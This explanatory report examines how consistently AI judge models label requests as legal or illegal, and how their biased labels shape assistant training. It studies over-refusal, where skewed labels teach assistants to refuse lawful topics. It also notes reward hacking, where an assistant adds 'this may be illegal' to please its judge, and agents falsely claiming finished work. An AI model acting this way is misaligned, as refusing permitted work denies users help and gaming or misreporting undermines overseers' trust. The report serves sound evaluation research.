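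Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer every time on 89 percent of the questions, but it matched the courts only slightly more than half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o did better than chance and Gemini worse, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin is based on counting all 10,000 answers from each model as separate evidence, although the 20 answers to each question mostly repeat each other. Counting the 500 questions instead, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three results clearly differs from chance.

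The models agreed with each other much more often than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude picked the same party 79 percent of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72 percent, and Claude and Gemini 70 percent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. Either way, two judge models that agree on a label may both disagree with a court.

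### Why ordinary requests should be more stable

These figures overstate how often a judge model would change its answer on everyday requests. Every question came from a case on which experienced judges disagreed, and o1 was told to balance the arguments. Most requests to an assistant raise no serious legal question, so a judge model should be much more likely to answer "lawful" than "illegal". The researchers' definition of instability is also strict, since a question counts as unstable if even one answer in 20 differs from the rest. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had a stability just below 100 percent.

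A study of refusals also suggests that models' decisions vary mostly in unclear cases. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once on 5 to 12 percent of requests at temperature 0, and on 13 to 24 percent at temperature 1.

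The models' decisions were by far the least stable on requests involving copyright. On average, the most common decision made up only 57 percent of the 20 responses, compared with 99 percent for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models had no clear standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The question is partly legal and depends on details such as how much text the user wants and whether the work is still protected.

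Answers to some ordinary requests could be as unstable as those on the appeals, because the requests leave out facts. A judge model asked whether someone may secretly record a phone call might assume the caller is in California in one run and in a state with one-party consent in the next. Both answers could be legally sound, like the contradictory answers that the expert read.

### What 20 identical answers can miss

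If a judge model gives its less common answer to a request on 5 percent of runs, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that 20 runs will all return the usual answer, making the request look perfectly stable. A developer would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the less common answer at least once.

| How often the model gives its less common answer | Two runs disagree | No change in 8 runs | No change in 20 runs |
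|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 10% | 66% | 36% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 12% |
| 30% | 42% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

The shares in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study are therefore minimums, and more runs would have exposed more unstable questions. For the same reason, the share of unstable items in a study with 20 runs isn't comparable with the share in a study with eight. Average stability, or how often two runs disagree, is a better basis for comparison because its expected value depends less on the number of runs.

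The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Requests sent together may run in similar batches, and a provider may return a stored answer instead of running the model again. Either would make a judge model look more stable than it is, so a developer should spread the runs over busy and quiet periods.

### Whether newer models are more stable

Newer models can give the same answer to a legal question every time when they have the relevant law and the answer is fairly clear. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the court had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most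 significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 received the full case file, including the statutes and precedents, in eight versions. It gave the designers' answer in all 25 runs of each version, even at temperature 1. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the designers' answer every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent and o4-mini in 79 percent. Human judges gave it 52 percent of the time.

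However, Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, because its wording and the cases allow a judge to choose the place of the accident. If they are right, half of GPT-5's runs all gave the same answer to a question on which lawyers could reasonably differ. A developer shouldn't take a judge model's consistent answers as a sign that the law is settled.

Tests on less clear-cut judgements still find some instability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked four judge models to choose the better of two answers to general questions, ten times each at temperature 0. The share of repeated verdicts that disagreed ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5 percent overall, but on the items where its verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of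 the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. A model with a low average rate of disagreement can therefore still label a small group of requests almost at random.

A newer model isn't always more stable. In Ayyagari's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdicts less often than Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark (3.6 against 5.2 percent). On another, where the judge scored answers separately, Sonnet 4.6 more often changed which of two models it scored higher (14.7 against 12.2 percent).

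*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether AI agents had disclosed that their work was incomplete. The model judged 774 items eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1 percent of them. A single verdict matched the most common one for that item 97.7 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed to have finished or had only failed to mention the unfinished work. Legality principles often require equally fine distinctions, such as the one between describing a crime and encouraging it.

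The stability of safety labels also depends on the texts being labeled. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, to label the responses in the refusal study. Some requests produced five identical responses at temperature 0, so any change in the label must have come from the judge. Haiku changed its label within one of the 643 identical sets from Llama 3.1 8B, but within nine of the 154 from Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the changes.

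The evidence suggests that models' answers now vary less on legal questions with clear answers but still vary on borderline ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the 500 appeals questions with models from 2026, so the size of any improvement on hard legal questions is unknown. Opus 4.8 gave inconsistent answers on 8.9 percent of items, which looks similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10.6 percent, but the tasks and the number of runs were different.

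### What a majority vote can and can't fix

A developer can make unstable labels more repeatable by running the judge model several times and keeping the most common answer. If each run independently returns "illegal" with probability p, the chance that at least three of five runs do so is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7, this gives 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84 percent. Two separate five-run votes then disagree 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two single runs.

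| "Illegal" in a single run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs works best when the model already answers a request fairly consistently, and doesn't help when it is equally likely to give either verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose repeatedly between closely matched answers. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs, and 15 runs on the least stable questions. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation came from the models' preference for whichever answer appeared first.

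A majority vote makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose lawyers consider the request in the 70 percent row lawful. A single run then gives the right label 30 percent of the time, but a majority of five gives it only 16 percent of the time and a majority of 11 only 8 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 has a similar effect on a judge model that answers in one word, because the model then always selects the more likely label.

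Voting improves agreement with lawyers only if the judge model's mistakes vary between runs. The hypothetical models X and Y, introduced earlier, both match the lawyers on 80 percent of items. Y makes its mistakes at random, so taking the majority of five runs raises its agreement to 94 percent. X makes the same mistakes in every run, so its agreement stays at 80 percent.

Real judge models make many mistakes like X's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voting could have changed the result only on the 53 unstable appeals questions. Even if its most common answer had matched the court on all of them, agreement would have risen from 53 percent to no more than about 58 percent. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on contracts, having it label 30 items three times in each of four prompt set-ups. The model gave the same label all 12 times on 25 items, but four of those 25 labels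 were wrong.

GPT-4.1's results in the accident case are the clearest example that consistent answers can be wrong. It always chose the law of the state where both parties lived, which matched the designers' answer for South Dakota but was wrong for Wyoming. Its answers were therefore 100 percent stable but only 50 percent accurate. Repeating the question more times would not have revealed the mistake without the correct legal answer for comparison.

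## Asking the same question in different words

To find out whether a label depends on one particular phrase, a developer has to rewrite the prompt and see whether the label changes, because repeating the same prompt can't reveal this. Some rewrites should change the label, so a lawyer first has to decide which ones.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rewrite for criminal cases. If a rewrite changes only the style or adds irrelevant background, the label should stay the same. If it changes a fact on which the outcome depends, such as intent or self-defence, the label should change if the law requires it. Developers need to test a judge model with both kinds, because a model that calls everything illegal would pass every test of the first kind.

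### Variants of the phone-recording request

The original request about secretly recording a call left out facts a lawyer would need for a definite answer. A better starting point for a test is: "My friend and I are both in California, on mobile phones, and she hasn't agreed to be recorded. How do I record our call without telling her?" The developer then asks the judge model, "Is the conduct behind this request lawful or unlawful?" A lawyer would answer "unlawful", because California requires everyone on such a call to consent to the recording.

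| Part rewritten | Change | Correct label | What the variant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "unlawful or lawful?" | Unlawful | Preference for the option in a certain position |
| Question | "Is the conduct unlawful, yes or no?" | Unlawful ("yes") | Preference for "yes" or "no" |
| Question | "Is the conduct lawful, yes or no?" | Unlawful ("no") | The same preference, with the meanings swapped |
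| Question | "Do you agree that the conduct is unlawful?" | Unlawful ("yes") | Tendency to agree |
| Request | "secretly" for "without telling her" | Unlawful | Reaction to a suspicious word |
| Request | Adds "Please help, I'm really upset" | Unlawful | Reaction to tone |
| Request | Adds that the user wants to remember the conversation | Unlawful | Whether any harmless purpose counts as an excuse |
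| Request | Private call on two corded landlines | Unlawful | A fact that changes the rule but not the answer |
| Request | The friend has agreed to be recorded | Lawful | Consent |
| Request | Both are in a state with one-party consent | Lawful | Jurisdiction |
| Request | The friend is extorting money and the user wants evidence | Lawful | Legally relevant purpose |

A developer can choose one wording for the question and keep it, but can't control how users phrase their requests. A judge model whose answers change only with the question's wording may therefore still be usable. If its answers change with the request's wording, it will treat users differently for no legal reason.

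Small rewrites can accidentally change the facts. "Secretly" is a fair substitute here only because the request already says that the friend hasn't agreed. In the original request, it would have hinted at a fact the request left out. Lawyers should therefore label every variant, without knowing which ones the developer meant to be neutral.

### Nine ways of asking about insurance

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of a question affects language models' answers, using 138 short scenarios about insurance disputes that Waldon and colleagues had written for a 2023 study of human readers. In one, a car policy covers damage to "car accessories" and a minor accident breaks the driver's GPS system. The models had to decide whether the policy covered the loss, considering only how ordinary English speakers would understand a word such as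 "accessory".

The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, as well as a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0 and read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so random variation between runs can explain little of their results.

Each of the 15 models answered 138 scenarios under nine wordings, which makes 2,070 model-scenario pairs. In 2,061 of them, the answer was "covered" under at least one wording and "not covered" under another. The next table shows how often the answer under each wording differed from the model's majority answer for the same scenario.

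| Question about whether John is covered | Went against the model's majority answer |
|---|---|
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| A. Covered, B. Not covered | 39% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| A. Not covered, B. Covered | 24% |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
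| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |

The figure of 2,061 is less bad than it sounds, because one answer out of nine that differs from the rest is enough to count. Nine coin tosses would also give mixed results 99.6 percent of the time, so the figure can't show whether a model is guessing or only answers differently on one awkward question.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than random guessing would be. It gave the same answer to all nine questions on only five scenarios, but one answer differed on another 63, and two differed on 57. On average, 82 percent of its answers to a scenario agreed with its majority answer, compared with 64 percent for coin tosses. When the researchers dropped the four wordings that caused the most trouble, GPT-4 was fully consistent on 92 of the 138 scenarios. Across all the models, the figure was about a third of scenarios.

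Some of the small models' answers barely depended on the scenario. The instruction-tuned Llama 1B answered "covered" for every scenario under the plain yes-or-no question, and its answers to the nine wordings split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. A model that always said "yes" and always picked the same letter would produce that split, since "yes" means "covered" under some wordings and "not covered" under others.

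The opposite danger is that a model is consistent because it gives the same answer whatever the facts. With the four hardest wordings removed, the base version of Llama 1B was consistent on 109 scenarios, more than GPT-4, but it too had answered "covered" to every scenario under the plain question.

#### How well the answers matched people's

Waldon and colleagues had collected about 30 lay judgements per scenario, so the models' answers could be compared with people's. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's under the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people said "covered". With a cut-off chosen afterwards to fit the human data, those probabilities predicted the majority's answer on 83 percent of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right on 61 percent. The only other model to account for more than half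 of the variation was the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, also under the plain question. Under one of the negated wordings, its answers were negatively correlated with people's.

GPT-4 sometimes confidently disagreed with human readers. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people did.

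These results probably understate how well today's judge models perform. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, none reasoned before answering, and "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is a hard question for people too. But the scenarios had been public since 2023, so GPT-4 and others may have been trained on them, which could have inflated their agreement with people's answers.

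The task also differs from labelling requests as illegal. The researchers studied how laypeople understand a word, and a lawyer could have good legal reasons to reject the lay majority's answer, so the 83 percent is not an estimate of agreement with lawyers. The finding about wording applies better to labelling requests, because a developer could use any of the same nine forms to ask whether a request is illegal.

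### Leaning towards "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same on nine tasks involving legal texts, such as deciding whether a statement is hearsay or a contract clause is void. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral version of each question named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

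The next table shows the share of the English answers that amounted to choosing the first option. In the last column, this means answering "no" to "Do you disagree?"

| Model | Two named options | Yes or no | Do you agree? | Do you disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
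| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Unlike people, the models became less likely to accept a statement when the question's wording encouraged agreement. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

The last column doesn't support that conclusion. When the models were asked whether they disagreed, answering "no" meant accepting the first option. If they had been biased towards the word "no", they would have accepted that option more often, but all five accepted it less often. Braun compared how often a model answered "no" in that column with how often it chose the second option in the neutral version, when the equivalent choice was the first. The figures fit a tendency to reject whatever statement the prompt contains, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no".

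For a developer's yes-or-no question, the two explanations lead to the same prediction. A model that leans towards "no" will call too many requests illegal if the question is "Is this lawful?" and too few if it is "Is this unlawful?"

The German task, which asks whether clauses in consumer contracts are valid or void, is the closest to labeling requests as legal or illegal. Llama 3.1 8B called 41 percent of the clauses void when asked to choose between "valid" and "void", but 95 percent when asked whether each clause was valid. GPT-4o's share fell from 83 to 63 percent. Braun found no consistent direction across models in German or Polish, so a developer would have to measure the effect of the wording in each model and language to correct for it.

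Braun ran each prompt once at temperature 1, so some individual answers would have changed even with the same wording. But random variation affects every version of the question and can't explain shifts this large in the totals.

### Paraphrases and newer models

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi varied both the question and the description of the facts in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), which Purushothama and colleagues summarise. Choi took five contract disputes from an article by the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who had used 20 machine-written paraphrases. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, then measured how the relative probability of the two answers changed between paraphrases. The answers varied considerably with the wording across different models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer.

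Choi used 2,000 versions, enough to show how widely a model's answers spread. Nine fixed questions can be used to identify which feature of the wording causes the answers to differ. But some of the paraphrases changed the text substantially, so part of the spread may come from changes in meaning that a lawyer would also have noticed.

Reasoning appears to have fixed much of the problem on the insurance task. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human judgements on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5 with fewer variants. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to rewording but still didn't match people's judgements well.

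The wording of the facts still matters for some recent models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote the facts in items from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, first in the words of a calm layperson and then in those of a distressed one, and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. Of three frontier models, at least one was almost unaffected while others were sensitive to the change, and the effects also depended on the area of law. This test comes closest to how people write to an assistant, since users are rarely lawyers and are sometimes upset.

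None of these studies used legality labels for requests. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that rewords requests to an AI assistant and compares a judge model's legality labels with lawyers' labels for each wording. Ludwig and colleagues averaged their incitement scores over six paraphrases, which makes the scores less dependent on any one wording but hides how much they vary between wordings.

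### Can models say what words ordinarily mean?

The insurance experiments grew out of a debate among US lawyers about whether courts should consult language models. American judges often give a legal text its "ordinary meaning", which is how an ordinary English speaker would understand it. Legality labels depend on such readings too, because a judge model has to interpret words like "confidential" in a statute or "encourages" in a principle.

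Hoffman and Arbel argue that models are a valuable way to find the ordinary meaning of a contract. They argue that the models don't need to be perfect, only harder to misuse than dictionaries and a judge's own intuition, which leave plenty of room for choosing the convenient answer.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta made a related argument in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom reasoned that models learn from everything from novels to comment threads, and so can predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases". In *United States v. Deleon*, which asked whether threatening someone with a gun left them "physically restrained", he described models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries. He also ran the same prompt many times, an attempt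 that Miller (2025) examines in *Extraordinary Meaning*, but repeating a prompt doesn't test whether different wording would change the answer.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025), which put questions from decided cases to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the questions, and on 83 percent of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do.

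Critics reply that a plausible answer isn't evidence of a sound method. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that people accept judges' opinions because judges work from legal sources to a conclusion. Models can produce equally persuasive text without doing that work. The objection has some force for judge models, since the models in the appeals study defended opposite results without any unsound legal analysis. Reading a judge model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check its label.

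Purushothama and colleagues also worry about "prompt shopping", in which a party keeps rewording the question until it gets the answer it wants from the model. A developer could do this accidentally by trying several wordings of a legality principle and keeping the one that produces the most convenient labels.

Both studies put GPT-4 at about 80 percent on yes-or-no questions, the form Martínez used and the one that worked best in the nine-way test, but they disagree about what to compare that figure with. Martínez points out that courts also depart from the lay majority. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in every five or six cases is too many for a court, especially as the model's output doesn't reliably show which answers are wrong. For a developer, comparing the model with people is more useful, but the people should be lawyers and the score should hold under more than one wording.

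### Sympathy, false authority and tone

Users also add details that are legally irrelevant but might influence a reader. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decided a criminal appeal with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, and with different precedents. Sympathy influenced half of the models that could read the full materials. Contrary to expectation, Gemini 2.5 Pro at one temperature setting was more likely to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. In all but one set-up, the precedent had a much stronger effect than sympathy. That is encouraging for legality labels, although a sad story in a request could still change some of them.

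Deliberately misleading additions make answers far less consistent. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 name the statutes that applied to cases under Chinese criminal law, then added material such as irrelevant expert opinions, invented legal authorities and instructions to reach a given verdict. GPT-5.2 gave the same set of statutes as before in only 6 percent of cases. This is a severe test, because the additions were meant to mislead and adding or dropping one statute counts as a change. It is little evidence of how mild rewording affects answers, but a user who wants help with something unlawful could easily cite an invented law that permits it.

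When the researchers changed facts that should alter the outcome, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes. The first score is hard to interpret alone, since a model that changed its answers at random would also do well on it.

A genuine legal argument in a request is harder to classify, because a good one might also rightly persuade a lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that models respond to the substance of arguments and not only to rhetorical skill. In one test, fewer than a third of the set-ups showed a significant effect. The set-ups that did covered eight judge models, including all four Claude models but not GPT-5.1.

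If the judge model compares two responses, as in Constitutional AI, the wording of the responses matters too. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *The Comparative Trap* that judge models tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, more so when they compare two answers than when they score each separately. A developer could test for this by lengthening one response without changing its advice, then checking whether the judge model still picks the same response as less illegal.

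### Reporting a rewording test

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of items that get a different label under a variant than under the original wording. Studies need to report it separately for each variant, next to the flip rate for repeating the original. The table shows invented results for 200 requests, 40 of which the lawyers call illegal. All variants keep the legal facts the same.

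| Variant | Flip rate | Changed to illegal | Changed to lawful | Agreement with lawyers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | – | – | – | 86% | 90% |
| Original repeated | 3% | 3 | 3 | 86% | 90% |
| Options reversed | 5% | 4 | 6 | 86% | 88% |
| "Is it lawful, yes or no?" | 18% | 34 | 2 | 73% | 98% |
| Distressed tone | 12% | 4 | 20 | 88% | 75% |

Reversing the options changes ten labels and repeating the prompt changes six, a difference too small to mean much with 200 requests. The yes-or-no question is the worst variant, lowering agreement with the lawyers by 13 points. Nearly all the labels it changes go from lawful to illegal, so the judge model labels too many requests illegal.

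A distressed tone slightly raises agreement with the lawyers because the model stops flagging some lawful requests, but it also makes the model miss ten of the 40 illegal requests instead of four. A developer who looked only at agreement would miss this and think the model handled upset users well. Flip rates alone would be just as misleading, since they don't show which of the two labels was right.

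The share of items whose labels flip under at least one variant rises with the number of variants. If eight rewordings each independently changed 10 percent of the labels, 57 percent of the items would flip at least once. The worst variant's flip rate is easier to interpret, provided the developer publishes that variant's wording and the number of variants tried.

Variants that change the legal facts need a different score, the share of items on which the model switches to the lawyers' new label. In the phone call example, the model should switch to "lawful" when the friend consents, when both callers are in a one-party state and when the user is recording an extortionist. Each of these changes should be scored separately, because a model might switch every time the friend consents but never when the jurisdiction changes.

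## What disagreement does to AI-feedback labels

A judge model's legal mistakes matter because an assistant learns from them. Wrong labels scattered at random can do very little damage, but the same number can do a great deal if they fall on the same kinds of request.

### From a wrong flag to a refusal

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, a judge model flagged 134 as illegal, and lawyers considered 96 of those lawful. Suppose the assistant writes a helpful response and a refusal to every request. Suppose also that the judge model prefers the refusal whenever it considers the request illegal, and the helpful response otherwise. The training data then contains 134 labels that favour refusing, and 96 of them (72 percent) are for lawful requests. Two other labels favour helping with an illegal request.

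The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Labels favouring refusal | Of these, on lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 134 | 96 (72%) |
| Only 30% of pairs contrast help with refusal | 40 | 29 (72%) |
| Judge model wrongly flags 2.5% of lawful requests, not 10% | 62 | 24 (39%) |
| 400 requests in 1,000 are illegal, not 40 | 440 | 60 (14%) |
| 9 requests in 1,000 are illegal | 108 | 99 (92%) |

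If fewer pairs contrast help with refusal, the number of wrong labels falls, but their share of the labels that favour refusing stays the same. The mix of requests matters much more, as it did for precision.

The example also assumes that every comparison uses a legality principle, but only about one in eight did in the 2022 Constitutional AI procedure. If the judge model always flags a certain kind of lawful request as illegal, and the other principles favour helping in a share p of their comparisons, the legality principle lowers the overall share to 7/8 of p. That turns a majority for helping into a majority for refusing only if p is between 50 and 57 percent. Legal errors would therefore have mattered most for requests that already looked somewhat harmful under the other principles.

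Training then adjusts the preference model's scores until the gap between two responses matches how often the labels favour one over the other. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model:

share of labels favouring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap therefore equals ln(share / (1 − share)). If 90 percent of the labels for some kind of request favour refusing, refusal leads by ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

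Reinforcement learning rewards the assistant for high scores but penalises it, with weight β, for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best possible assistant under this trade-off multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this standard result. Suppose an assistant originally refuses 10 percent of lawful requests about recording calls, and mistaken labels raise the score for refusing to 2.2 above the score for answering. The assistant ends up refusing half of these requests if β is 1, and 90 percent if β is 0.5.

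### Errors that fall at random

Random errors weaken what the assistant learns but don't reverse it. If a share e of preference labels flips at random, a response that deserves to win with probability p wins this share of the labels:

observed share = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74, and the learned gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. If an assistant started equally likely to help or refuse and was trained with β = 0.5, it would then give the better response 89 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

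| Labels flipped at random | Observed share for the better response | Learned gap | Labels needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 2.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 6× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 16× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 68× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column shows roughly how many more labels a developer would need to be equally sure which response is better. That number climbs steeply once disagreement passes 30 percent, but more data always helps as long as disagreement is below 50 percent.

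Experiments in two 2024 papers fit this pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and found that the models trained on them still ranked responses fairly well, although the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent, as the formula implies. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* measured how often a trained model's answers won comparisons. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45 percent noise but made it worse at 50 percent.

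Other experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate preference model. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at picking the better response fell from 63.6 to 55.2 percent as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40 percent. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) also reports a significant drop at high noise rates.

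Whether graded labels such as 0.7 protect against wrong labels better than all-or-nothing ones depends on how training uses them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared the two kinds on a planning task with 30 percent of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO with all-or-nothing labels won 80 percent of its comparisons against a fixed model. One method that used graded labels won 81 percent, and another won 71 percent.

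Wang and colleagues go further and try to correct for the noise by inverting the formula during training. An observed share of 0.74 then counts as 0.9 if the developer sets the noise rate to 20 percent. The true rate is usually unknown, but they prove that, under their assumptions, a guess that is too high still leads to the right solution. They also assume a single noise rate that applies equally in both directions.

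### Errors that lean one way

Over-flagging violates that assumption. California law allows people to secretly record someone who is extorting them. Suppose users ask how to do this, and the judge model favours refusing in 90 percent of such comparisons. The table shows the chance that most labels for this kind of request favour the wrong response.

| Number of labels | 20% of labels flipped at random | Judge model favours refusing 90% of the time |
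|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 90% |
| 5 | 11% | 99% |
| 25 | 0.5% | More than 99.9% |

Twenty-five labels are almost certain to give the right result if the judge model's errors are random, but the wrong one if it over-flags. In that case, collecting more labels from the same judge only increases the assistant's confidence in the wrong result.

The effect of the 96 wrong labels in the original example therefore depends on which requests they concern. If they were spread evenly over the 960 lawful requests, about 90 percent of the labels for every topic would be right, and the assistant would learn to help with every topic. If all 96 concerned secret recording, lock-picking and prescription drugs, the assistant could learn to refuse those topics almost every time. The judge model's raw agreement with the lawyers would be 90.2 percent in both cases. The speech studies suggest that real errors are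 closer to the second pattern, because models flagged offensive but lawful posts far more often than chance would explain.

Corrections designed for random noise can make this worse. If 74 percent of the labels for a lawful topic wrongly favour refusing and the developer assumes 20 percent random noise, Wang and colleagues' formula raises that share to 90 percent. Their method also reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned. This is sensible if those labels are random mistakes, but on an over-flagged topic they would be the few correct ones.

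An assistant may also learn to exploit a judge model's bias, a risk that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes for biased judges in general. For example, if a judge reacts to any hint of crime, the assistant could earn high scores by adding "this may be illegal" to answers about lawful activities.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes judge bias as overconfidence about particular groups of items, such as answers from models related to the judge. Over-flagging fits this description if the groups are kinds of lawful request, so a developer should measure error rates by topic as well as overall.

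*Impact of Preference Noise* seems to offer evidence against this, since it found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. However, it measured average performance, which could stay high even if an assistant refused every request about one lawful topic. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on legality labels with a known bias and measured its refusals, so the case against over-flagging relies more on arithmetic than on experiments.

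### Five judge models and 56 rules

Some errors are skewed in one direction because of how judge models interpret the principle. He et al. tested this on 56 rules adapted from an Anthropic constitution for Claude. They turned each instruction for choosing between responses into a requirement for a single response. For example, "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom" became a rule that the response must support and encourage freedom.

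The five judge models were Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, all released in 2024 or 2025. For each rule, they labeled the assistant's response as compliant or non-compliant. The responses came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The models always chose their most likely answer, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

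On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required responses to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the judges disagreed on it in 94 percent of conversations. They disagreed in 86 percent on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, and in 21 percent on one of the least disputed rules, which concerned freedom of thought and expression.

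He and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly the judges split. With five judges, entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they divide three to two. Entropy averaged 0.81 for the equality rule, which implies that the judges divided three to two in roughly half of the conversations.

A single judge model's consistency is a poor guide to how much different models will disagree. When the researchers told Qwen2.5 to apply different methods of interpretation, its verdicts changed less on the equality rule than on almost any other rule, but the five models disagreed most on that rule.

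#### Where the legality rules rank

Four of the 56 rules mention illegality:

- Rule 7 forbids "unlawful" content, along with objectionable, deceptive or inaccurate content.
- Rule 10 forbids association with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activities".
- Rule 27 forbids illegal behaviour in a list that includes toxicity and racism.
- Rule 35 forbids "encouraging illegal, unethical, or immoral activity".

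None of the four rules is among the 19 with the highest entropy across the five judge models, so each had an average entropy of no more than 0.38. None is among the 20 rules on which Qwen2.5's verdicts depended most on the method of interpretation, although a rule against giving legal advice ranked twentieth. None is among the five most stable rules either.

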